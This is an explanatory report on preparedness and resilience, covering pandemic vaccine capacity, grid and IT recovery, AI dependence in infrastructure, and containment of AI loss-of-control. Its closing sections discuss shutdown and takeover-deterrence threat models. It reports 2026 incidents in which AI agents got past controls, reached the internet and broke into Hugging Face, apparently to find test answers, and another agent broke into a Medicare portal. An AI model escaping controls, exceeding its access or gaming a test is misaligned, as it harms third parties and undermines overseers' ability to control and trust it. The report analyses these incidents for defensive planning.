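The United States shows how a high score can mislead. It still ranked first in 2021, yet its mortality ratio was only the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries. It had laboratories and plans, but the states followed different policies and early rules delayed the use of diagnostic tests. The scores' designers can fairly reply that they meant them to reveal gaps, not to forecast deaths. A government that wants to know how it would fare in a crisis needs other evidence, such as exercises in which officials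 have to use their existing plans and resources.

### The value of vaccines, and of having them sooner

A national score combines dozens of capacities. Researchers can say more about a single one, and vaccines are the most studied.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had prevented only about 2.5 million deaths by the end of 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. The estimates differ mostly because of their assumptions about how deadly infection was and how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines, a number nobody can observe. Even the lower estimate is a very large benefit for one technology.

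The 100 Days Mission is an international goal, set in 2021, of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues, also at Imperial, estimated that meeting this goal for COVID-19 would have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths, or 11 million with more investment in factories and health systems. Their model is closely related to Watson's, so these figures would also be much lower under Ioannidis's assumptions.

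A vaccine that exists on day 100 protects few people until factories have made billions of doses. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) note that about two years passed between the detection of COVID-19 and the production of enough vaccine for 70% of the world, and that expanding production took most of that time. At their peak, the makers of mRNA vaccines produced 580 million doses a month. At that rate, making two doses each for 70% of the world's people would take about 19 months.

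Companies have little reason to build the extra factories in advance. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2021 the capacity to vaccinate one more person a year was worth $5,800 to society, while a dose sold for $6 to $40. A firm that delivered three months sooner usually earned no more for it. In a later book chapter, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster and other colleagues look at how governments could reward speed and spare capacity.

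### Preventing outbreaks compared with preparing for them

Glennerster and colleagues propose that governments pay for vaccine production capacity themselves before a pandemic begins. Their programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. With further investment once a pandemic began, the world could make enough vaccine for 70% of its population in six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for the pandemic and then built capacity as fast as they could.

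Compared with waiting, the programme has an estimated net gain of $504 billion in present value. It brings $539 billion more in benefits and costs $35 billion more, a return of about 15 to 1. This estimate allows for the chance that no vaccine works and assumes that vaccines can prevent only half of the harm that would otherwise remain. Changing any one of the main assumptions within a reasonable range still leaves a gain of at least $288 billion, and pandemics would have to be twenty times rarer than assumed for waiting to be the better choice. The cost figures are less reliable, since they come partly from news reports and interviews with people in the industry.

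In *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022) argue for acting earlier still, by reducing spillover, the spread of viruses from animals to people. They propose monitoring animal viruses and the wildlife trade, making livestock farms safer, closing China's wildlife farms and halving tropical deforestation. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health puts the total cost at about $20 billion a year, but the separate items add up to between $22 billion and $31 billion, including $19 billion for closing the wildlife farms.

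Bernstein and colleagues compare this cost with the losses from all new animal viruses, which they estimate kill 3.3 million people in an average year. Valuing each life at $107,000, the lowest figure they consider, gives a loss of $350 billion a year. They add $212 billion a year in lost income.

Both loss figures are open to doubt. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the 1918 influenza dominates the death toll. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that without it the average falls from 3.3 million deaths a year to 0.4 million. An estimate of catastrophic risk should include the worst event of the century, but medicine has improved a great deal since 1918, so counting it in full probably overstates the danger. The income figure looks weaker because it assumes that each of 28 outbreaks since 1950 cost an average of 0.6% of world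 income, even though the list includes a virus that killed about ten people.

A more basic gap is that Bernstein and colleagues do not measure how far their proposals would reduce the risk. They only calculate what hypothetical reductions of 10% and 50% would be worth. If only the value of lives saved is counted, at the lowest value per life, the programme would pay for itself by preventing 6% to 9% of expected deaths. If the 1918 influenza pandemic is also left out of the data, it would have to prevent between half and three quarters of them. At the highest value per life, preventing about 1% would be enough even without the 1918 data.

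| | Preventing spillover (Bernstein and colleagues) | Vaccine capacity (Glennerster and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $22–31 billion a year | $60 billion at the start, then $5 billion a year |
| Expected deaths from outbreaks | 3.3 million a year | About 240,000 a year |
| Value of one life | $107,000 to $6.4 million | $1.3 million |
| Benefit reported | The whole loss from outbreaks, at least $350 billion a year in lives | A net gain of $504 billion over waiting, in the next major pandemic only |
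| Effect of the programme | Assumed in scenarios | Calculated from a model of vaccine production |

The two headline figures cannot be compared directly, because one is an annual loss that a programme might reduce by some unknown amount and the other is the extra benefit of a specific programme. The studies also differ on the size of the problem. Glennerster and colleagues estimate mortality losses of $519 billion a year. Removing their allowance for future economic growth (a factor of about 1.67) and dividing by $1.3 million a life gives about 240,000 deaths a year, a fourteenth of the other study's figure.

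Prevention and preparation can still be roughly compared. If 240,000 people die each year and each death is valued at $1.3 million, the annual loss is about $312 billion, and spillover prevention would pay for itself by reducing that loss by 7% to 10%. That seems achievable, but nobody has shown that these measures would do it. The evidence for vaccine capacity is stronger because its effect is easier to model, but this doesn't show that preparation has the higher return.

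Published rankings of returns call for the same caution. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* lists returns of 10 or 11 to 1 for preventing outbreaks at their source and 2 to 5 to 1 for research on vaccine platforms. Those figures come from different studies with different methods, and Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of 15 to 1 for vaccine factories would put vaccines ahead of prevention.

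### South Korea and the empty stockpiles

All these returns depend on the capacity still existing when a pandemic arrives. South Korea still had that capacity in 2020. Five years earlier, a traveller had brought home MERS, a coronavirus much deadlier than the one that causes COVID-19, and had visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, and the public was furious with the government's response.

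The government then changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and officials could trace contacts through phone and payment records. It also strengthened its disease control agency. In December 2019 the agency's experts rehearsed a scenario in which a Korean family caught an unknown pneumonia in China. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases of COVID-19, officials asked test makers to start work, and the regulator approved the first test about a week later.

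By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded fewer than 20 COVID-19 deaths per million people, while the United States had recorded more than 1,000. The 2019 Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States first and South Korea ninth. Preparation does not explain the whole difference, since several of South Korea's neighbours also did well and many people there already wore masks when ill. Most of South Korea's infections came in 2022, after the great majority of adults had been vaccinated.

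Other governments had once been better equipped than they were in 2020. The United States handed out about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. It had about 12 million in early 2020, when officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. France let a reserve of around a billion surgical masks fall to 117 million. Starting in 2006, California spent about $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and respirators. It stopped paying to maintain them in 2011 to save less than $6 million a year, about 3% of the purchase price.

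Glennerster and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies were reportedly shutting down mRNA vaccine capacity as demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell. Programmes to prevent spillover, the spread of viruses from animals to people, are also vulnerable. PREDICT, an American project that trained local staff to find new animal viruses, ran from 2009 to 2020. *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread* credits it with transforming the field but warns that such programmes depend on changing government priorities. The US government closed PREDICT's parent agency, USAID, in 2025.

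Paying for reserve capacity does not guarantee that it will work. The American company Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to keep vaccine capacity ready, but during the COVID-19 pandemic it contaminated the Johnson & Johnson vaccine it was making. Glennerster and colleagues would therefore encourage factories to make other vaccines between pandemics. Regular production keeps staff in practice and exposes faults early, and they assume it would also recover 70% of the yearly cost.

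### Why governments let preparedness lapse

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied the incentives behind such decisions by comparing county-level US presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness.

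Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of later damage. If so, politicians were neglecting an excellent investment because voters gave them no credit for it. The $15 estimate is less certain than the voting pattern because it compares places that received different amounts of money and may have differed in other ways. The voting pattern is easier to believe because people remember receiving a cheque after a flood but can't identify the houses that better drains saved.

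Governments also have reasons of their own, apart from voters, to underinvest in preparedness. A finance ministry must fund a stockpile every year, but the disaster may come under a different government. Countries also have an incentive to leave the expense to others. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, a country that builds vaccine capacity in advance competes less for supplies during the pandemic, which helps countries that built none. In the same model, the United States would still gain $61 billion by acting alone, and Brazil $15 billion.

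South Korea's experience suggests that a frightening recent failure can overcome these incentives for at least five years. The American experience with respirators suggests that a mild one does not, since the 2009 pandemic killed far fewer people than officials had feared. It would be better not to depend on memory. A legislature can commit funds for many years, or require an agency to report publicly what is in the warehouse and when it expires, so that voters can at least judge the state of the stockpile. A later legislature determined to save money could still reverse either measure.

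### What carries over to AI

Pandemic preparation is the part that applies most directly to dangerous AI, because a vaccine factory is useful whether a virus came from a bat or from someone who had an AI model's help. Glennerster and colleagues based their estimates on natural epidemics since 1600 and did not count deliberate attacks. Even without that extra risk, their programme would be worth its cost, with a gain of $504 billion. If AI doubled the rate at which pandemics arrive, the gain would rise to $749 billion.

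This argument is somewhat weaker against an intelligent attacker because a person, unlike a natural virus, can plan around a country's vaccines. National averages are also less informative when someone chooses the target. Suppose a country raises the share of its water utilities with decent computer security from 80% to 95%. A fault that strikes utilities at random would then be a quarter as likely to hit an unprotected one, but an attacker who needs only one unprotected utility, and can easily scan for it, would still have many to choose from.

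Preparedness for AI will also go out of date faster than preparedness for pandemics. Ledesma and colleagues got nearly the same results from the 2019 and 2021 editions of the index, because national health capacities change slowly. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, the tasks will be about 34 times as long in two years. A cyber readiness score published every two years would describe defences against an outdated form of the threat.

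The political neglect seen with pandemics, however, is more likely to recur with AI-enabled biological attacks, which would be rare, than with ordinary AI-enabled crime. Glennerster and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 at about 1% a year, so an official can neglect respirator supplies for a whole career without a pandemic exposing the failure. Cyberattacks happen every week, so a hospital that neglects its backups may discover the problem within a year or two, and its insurer may ask about the backups sooner.

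Pandemic planning also tends to consider one emergency at a time. Glennerster and colleagues' calculation stops after the next major pandemic, and most countries' plans count on some help from elsewhere. In the spring of 2020, dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies because they all needed the same goods. Several AI-enabled crises could also overlap, since a model, once released, would be available to every attacker at once. A reserve big enough for one emergency may be far too small if the same few specialists must handle an outbreak and a wave of attacks on hospital computers at the same time.

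The findings on trust apply more to defences that require more of ordinary people. Bollyky and colleagues linked trust to fewer infections but not to better survival among the infected, which makes sense if trust works mainly by changing what people do. An engineered pandemic would require the same kind of cooperation from the public, while automatic browser updates require much less. Cyberattacks also call for public trust when officials have to tell people to boil their water or stay away from a hospital, and AI makes it easy to forge such warnings or to imitate the official who denies them.

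Bollyky and colleagues argue that governments can build trust even during a crisis. In Liberia's Ebola epidemic, local youth leaders, pastors and imams learned to visit households every day and identify the sick, and people listened because they already knew these visitors. A health department or water utility could likewise agree in advance with local doctors, clergy and radio stations on how they will confirm that an emergency message is real.

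## Keeping essential services running after a failure

A pandemic stockpile has to last for months, but after an attack on a power grid or a hospital network, operators need backups that work within hours. They have to keep a reduced service going while the damage lasts, which requires different equipment and skills from the next task, restoring full service.

In most responses, operators first disconnect the affected machines so that the fault or the intruder cannot reach the rest, even if that means switching off equipment that still works. Staff run what they can by hand while engineers rebuild the computers from offline backups, which are copies kept off the network so that an attacker cannot delete or encrypt them.

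| Service | How it continues | How it restarts | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Operators cut off some areas to save the rest | Plants that need no outside power start the others | Spare transformers, which often take over two years to make |
| Water | Staff work pumps and valves by hand, and towers supply stored water | Engineers reload the control computers from clean copies | Staff, and fuel for generators |
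| Hospitals | Doctors use generators and paper records, and ambulances go elsewhere | Technicians restore the most urgent systems first | Fuel, water, and staff who can work on paper |
| Payments | People use cash, cheques, or cards that work offline | Banks reconcile their records and reopen | Cash, and power for cash machines |
| Food | Shops sell their stock for cash | Warehouses resume automatic ordering | Refrigeration, and diesel for lorries |

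American water utilities had to operate manually in July 2026, when hackers attacked water systems in several states. Some utilities took their systems offline and told customers to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). According to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, the attackers targeted small industrial computers that utilities had connected to the internet. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* reports that an attack there disabled remote monitoring but did not interrupt water or sewer service. A city with hundreds of sites may not have enough staff to check its tanks in person, as a township can.

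Services also depend on one another. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) cites a 2018 federal study in which US infrastructure advisers warned that a hospital might regain electricity but still be unable to work without water or sewage service. The advisers also found that people had a poor understanding of how long different services could last without power, which makes it hard to decide what to restore first. PCAST, a council that advises the US president on science, proposed setting a minimum level of delivery for each essential service. For example, a water utility might have to show that it could supply every hospital for a week without its computers. Inspectors could check this by having the utility switch the computers off.

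### Restarting the Spanish grid, hour by hour

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting power to more than 50 million people. Rising voltage, rather than an attack, made generators disconnect, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the European investigation, reports that the automatic defences worked as designed. But engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, so they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

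Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators cannot simply switch a dead grid back on. They can bring in power from a neighbouring grid or use a black start, in which a plant that can start without outside power, usually a hydroelectric one, supplies a small, separate "island" of the grid. Other plants use the island's power to start, and operators later join such islands together.

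The first help came at 12:43, when a substation near the border received power from France, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid. Red Eléctrica also asked hydroelectric plants to begin black starts.

In *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, Ortiz Noval describes the work at e-distribución, a local network company with 10.6 million customers without power. By 14:00 it had reconnected 1% of them. Its staff at first added demand in steps of 25 or 50 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes, because a larger step could have overwhelmed the few generators supplying an isolated section of the grid. In the south, the power failed again and operators had to start over from zero. Black starts, which restart the grid without outside power, failed in at least six areas, which then had to wait for power from their neighbours.

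At 19:37, seven hours after the collapse, operators had restored a fifth of demand, according to Enlit. By about 22:00, e-distribución had reconnected half its customers. Operators had restored 61% of Spanish demand at midnight and 82% at 2:50, according to Strategic Energy. About half of that improvement came from demand falling as people went to bed. The power supplied rose only from 14.1 to 16.6 gigawatts, which would have met 72% of the midnight level of demand.

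Red Eléctrica had power in every transmission substation by 4:00 and had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00. E-distribución reached 99% in its own area only at 11:00, after crews had visited substations that had lost their remote connections. Its staff had carried out about 25,500 operations.

The connections to France and Morocco probably did most to speed up the recovery, since many black starts failed. Telephone systems failed at power stations and local network companies, some black-start plants were difficult to start, and solar panels that operators could not control destabilised the islands. The investigators found that these problems slowed the recovery, and they want grid operators and key power stations to have at least 24 hours of communications that don't rely on public networks.

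After a cyberattack, engineers would also have to be sure that the intruder was gone, and they could not trust what their screens showed. Manual operation helps with both problems. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored service within about six hours by sending crews to close the switches by hand, although they worked without some of their control systems for months.

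Spain's main employers' organisation estimated that the 2025 blackout cost €1.6 billion. Eight people reportedly died in Spain and Portugal, but the true number may be much higher. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimate that 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the following two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no increase in Portugal and cannot explain the regional differences. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had given a similar estimate of 147 over three days, but with a range that included zero.

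### Why another backup may add little

A backup helps most when it fails for different reasons from the main system. Suppose that a service has two units, each out of order 1% of the time, and needs only one of them. If their failures are independent, both are out 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If they share a fraction s of their failures, and each unit is out a fraction p of the time, then

chance that both are out = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

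If a tenth of failures are shared, the chance of both systems failing is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times higher than if their failures were independent. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault disables several supposedly independent backups at once.

| Arrangement | Time without service each year |
|---|---|
| One unit | 88 hours |
| Two units, independent | 53 minutes |
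| Two units, a tenth of failures shared | 9.5 hours |
| Three units, a tenth of failures shared by all three | 8.8 hours |
| Two units, a hundredth of failures shared | 1.7 hours |

Adding a third unit of the same kind cuts downtime by about 40 minutes a year, while making the two existing units different enough that they share only 1% of their failures cuts it by nearly eight hours. These figures cover only accidents. An attacker would deliberately look for faults the units share, so the risk from attacks could be much higher.

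Microsoft ran into this problem on 12 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration of the servers that carry its email traffic. Maintenance had left fewer servers in use, traffic from Teams had moved onto them, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could have handled all three without the defect. Instead, some stopped responding, and the system automatically moved their traffic to the remaining servers, which could fail in the same way.

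A Microsoft Outlook outage took email down for almost 24 hours (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in one key part of the network had stopped responding (Spiker, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, 2026). The defective software had been in use worldwide for over three months. Microsoft's tests missed the defect partly because the company had focused on less powerful machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones. A system meant to contain such failures also failed (Endicott, *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, 2026).

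Cloud providers and other suppliers create the same risk for otherwise unconnected customers. In October 2026, a suspected cyber incident at one company, CUSI, disrupted bill payments at utilities in several US states (Topping, 2026, *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*). Customers could still pay by cash or cheque, which don't depend on CUSI's computers.

However, staff who use two different systems have to learn and update both, and a small utility may do that badly. Using different systems also doesn't protect secrets. If both hold the same patient records, the service survives the loss of either one, but a thief needs to break into only one to steal the records.

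### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

In June 2017, Russian military hackers put malicious software, later named NotPetya, into an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself and made the computers it reached unusable. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion worldwide. The shipping company Maersk lost $250 million to $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Its chairman said volumes fell by only about 20% during this time because staff did so much of the work by hand.

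Maersk's recovery depended on luck. As the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired*, about 150 of the company's servers held the records of who could log in to what. Each copied its data to the others, so any one could replace the rest, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees flew it to Britain. An offline backup would also have preserved the records.

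On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash each time they started. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft.

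Recovery was slow because most of the crashed machines could not receive a repair over the network. Someone had to restart each one in a special mode and delete a file. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows software was running again within six days. Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its rivals, cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days, and put its losses at $500 million. Even after its computers were working, the program that matches crews to flights could not catch up with the backlog of changes. A restoration plan therefore has to cover both the machines and the work that piles up while they are down.

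In both cases, the damage spread through a software update, which is also how defenders close the patch gap. Suppliers should send each update to a small share of machines first. This is a better precaution than delaying every update, which would leave known flaws open for longer. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for the type of file that had caused the crash. They would help less against an attacker who could keep malicious software inactive until every machine had received it.

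### AI inside the infrastructure

AI can help operators recover, for example by finding the cause of a fault faster, but it can also add a new point of failure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

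Pendleton and colleagues point out that operators increasingly use AI to manage the grid and communications networks, while AI needs data centres, which in turn need power, water and communications. This mutual dependence could be a serious problem in a black start. If the engineers restarting a grid needed advice from a model in a distant data centre, they would also need a working connection to it, and in Spain even the telephones failed at some companies.

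They also expect AI to replace human workers gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. This is probably their most important point for recovery. The water utilities attacked in July 2026 could switch to manual operation because they still had people who knew how to run the pumps. If a utility lets those people go, its emergency plan may still include manual operation long after nobody there can do it.

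Reducing automation can also make a service less safe. During the Spanish collapse, operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time. The investigators recommended automating it. A simple controller that follows a fixed rule is easy to test and works without an outside connection. An AI model on another company's servers is harder to test and needs that connection, so the two call for different requirements. Operators could use AI for advice or efficiency, and keep a simple controller and trained staff for when the AI fails.

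AI models could also make many services fail at once. If hundreds of utilities rely on the same model, one outage or misleading input could affect them all. A backup model from the same company gives little protection. A customer that used Claude Fable 5 as the backup for Mythos 5 would have lost both when Anthropic switched them off in June 2026.

SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to give AI companies, data centres and specialised hardware the same official status as power and water. The group argues that the effects of an attack on any of these could spread across many industries. The status would give AI companies access to federal security resources, but it would not give a water utility a backup if its AI provider went down. Each operator of an essential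 service would still need to practise working without AI, which would also help if officials had to shut down an AI service.

### Food and long outages

In a short outage, most places still have food, but shops have trouble selling it. Card readers stop, freezers begin to warm up, and petrol stations can't pump diesel for lorries without electricity. Some of these problems are cheap to fix. Sweden, where few people still use cash, set a target of July 2026 for enabling offline card payments for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel.

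Outages that last for months are much harder to manage. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the last customers waited about eleven months for power. The island could import food and equipment from places with working grids. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, studies what would happen if much of the world lost its electricity and industry at the same time. A severe solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyberattack might cause such a loss.

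Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, a team that included ALLFED researchers, estimated in 2024 how losing industry would affect harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. Farmers would run out of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and many could not irrigate their fields. In the first year, when they could still ration existing stocks, yields would be 15% to 37% below normal, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal. Some regions, including parts of Europe and the Americas, could lose up to 75%. Most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial products.

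A loss of 40% would not have to starve 40% of people, because farmers feed about a third of the world's grain to animals and people could eat much of it instead. ALLFED's researchers have also proposed backup radio networks that would let governments keep sending instructions, and plans for making simple tools and growing food with little industry. Moving the food might be harder than growing it, since the regions with the largest losses could be far from those with a surplus and lorries would have little fuel.

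The scenario is extreme, and nobody has shown that an AI-enabled attack could cause it. Power companies run many separate grids with different equipment, which makes a worldwide failure less likely. But a radio network and a written plan cost far less than a food reserve for everyone, and both would be useful in a regional outage.

### Whether spare capacity is worth the cost

The best evidence on returns on resilience spending comes from natural disasters. The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American nonprofit, estimated in 2019 that federal grants for reducing disaster damage had saved $6 for every dollar spent, and that strengthening utilities and transport had saved $4. The World Bank estimated the same year that making new infrastructure in poorer countries more resilient would add about 3% to its cost and return $4 for every extra dollar spent.

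These returns do not apply directly to attacks, because engineers know roughly how often a river floods but nobody knows how often attackers will succeed in five years' time. The evidence is most relevant to measures that help whatever caused the failure, such as generators, spare transformers and trained crews.

An operator can still work out how likely an outage has to be before a backup pays for itself. Suppose a backup data centre costs a hospital group $1 million a year. Each day without computers costs the group $2 million, and the backup would shorten a serious outage from ten days to two. The backup would then save $16 million per outage, so it is worth buying if such outages happen at least once in 16 years. If a shared fault would disable the backup in half of them, they would have to happen at least once in eight years to justify buying it.

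Critics of redundancy object, often rightly, that organisations pay for backups every year and then find that they don't work. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Bellevue Hospital in New York had generators on an upper floor, safe from the flood, but the pumps that supplied their fuel were in the basement. Staff and soldiers carried fuel up 13 flights of stairs before the hospital evacuated its patients.

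A backup that sits idle can break without anyone noticing. If it breaks on average once every N years, and staff test it every T years and repair any fault at once, then for short intervals

chance that it is broken when needed ≈ T ÷ 2N

A generator that breaks once in 20 years would therefore be out of order about 7.5% of the time if it were tested every three years, but about 0.2% of the time if it were tested monthly. American hospitals test their generators every month. The European investigators recommended compulsory black-start tests every three years. That seems infrequent given how many black starts failed in Spain, although these tests are much harder to arrange than running a generator for half an hour.

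A test also has to resemble the emergency. Starting a generator would not have revealed that Bellevue's pumps could flood, and checking that a backup file exists does not show how long it takes to rebuild a hospital's records from it. Realistic tests sometimes cause outages, so managers put them off. Managers can reduce that risk by testing one part at a time, at a quiet hour, with extra staff on duty and a way to switch back.

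## When the AI system itself is the threat

A hospital can restore its records from an offline backup whether a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent deleted them. But people designed most defences to stop human attackers, who need sleep and money and usually fear prison. An AI system acting against its operators' intentions may have none of these weaknesses, and it may study the defences and plan around them. Whether resilience still works against such a system depends first on how much control people have lost.

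### Degrees of loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that published definitions disagree about whether people can ever regain control and about how capable the AI has to be. They therefore sort events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gives three degrees:

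- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It falls short of the economic threshold that the US government uses for a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

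Outside defences plausibly matter for deviations and bounded loss of control. They help against strict loss of control only if they stop an event from getting that far, since nobody would be left to recover. These degrees describe outcomes, so good defences can lower the degree of an event. The same AI agent could cause a deviation on a well-divided network and something much worse on a network where one login opens everything. Responders will not know at the start which degree they face.

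Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more and more access, until a single trigger could be enough for people to lose control. The trigger might be a malfunction or misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They think malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment. They advise operators to apply least privilege to AI systems too, including by removing any tool a task doesn't need. This works even if no one knows what goals the system is pursuing. But the same pressures reward operators who grant more access.

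### Noticing, containing and restoring

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* covers only catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so it excludes most deviations in AI behavior. It divides incident management into detecting, verifying and containing an incident, removing the threat, and recovering. It leaves detection and verification to others, although officials would need to be very sure of what they are facing before using the most drastic responses it describes.

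Containment means cutting off what an AI system needs to keep running and spreading, such as data centres, networks and electricity. At the lowest level, a developer isolates or switches off a system within a single data centre. At the next level, authorities close groups of data centres or break up networks. At the highest level, they shut down power or industrial production, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

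Gruetzemacher wants different procedures for accidents and for adversaries. Automatic circuit breakers suit fast accidents, such as many AI agents competing for resources faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading in a crash. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an AI system that is resisting, officials would instead escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that it worked. Neither procedure suits a gradual loss of control, which he also counts as an accident. If people slowly forget how to run their infrastructure without AI, there may be no single event that trips a breaker.

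After responders stop an AI system, copies of it may survive elsewhere and start again once networks and power return, so responders have to remove the copies before lifting the restrictions. Replacing the affected hardware would be the surest method and probably the most expensive. Machines that come back online should start in a diagnostic mode, and operators can then restore services as they would after any other attack.

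The plan's weakest assumption is that authorities can reach the right machines. An AI system that had spread to household computers might survive the closure of every large data centre. If it had spread abroad, a government would have to get other countries' cooperation or violate their sovereignty.

### Two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" in two senses. The first is limiting what an AI system could damage or take over, so that regaining control always remains possible. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment that people control, and power plants could have physical shutdown switches that no computer can override.

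The second sense is society's ability to survive containment. If a shutdown would leave cities without food or medicine, officials will hesitate to order one, and a capable AI system might count on that. A simple rule, ignoring all but money, shows how much this matters. A shutdown is worth ordering if

p × q × L > C

where p is the probability that the incident is real, q the chance that the shutdown stops it, L the loss it would otherwise cause, and C the cost of the shutdown. Suppose that L is $500 billion, q is one half and C is $50 billion. Officials should then act only if they are more than 20% sure that the incident is real. If backup power, food stocks and practised manual operation cut the cost of a shutdown to $10 billion, 4% is enough. They could act much earlier, before verification was complete.

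Gruetzemacher considers food supply the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he writes that no state has acted on that research. He also argues that both kinds of resilience could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. Deterrence would work only if the system weighs its chances of success and believes that officials would order the shutdown.

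### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested detection, notification and response on a small scale. In June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Its agents got onto the internet despite controls meant to prevent this and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to find answers to the test.

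| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed it first | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | 20 July, 9 days after the intrusion began | 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's monitoring system, which uses an AI model to separate real threats from routine alerts. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced stolen credentials. Hugging Face still did not know which model was responsible when it announced the incident on 16 July, but its defences had worked anyway, as outside defences are supposed to. However, the company could only remove the agents from its own network, and somebody else had to switch them off.

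OpenAI was slower to notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert two days later led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July the two companies matched their evidence. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its own security team had discovered the activity. Paganini (2026), writing on Security Affairs, relates that Reuters' sources said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI found the activity itself but too late to protect anyone outside the company.

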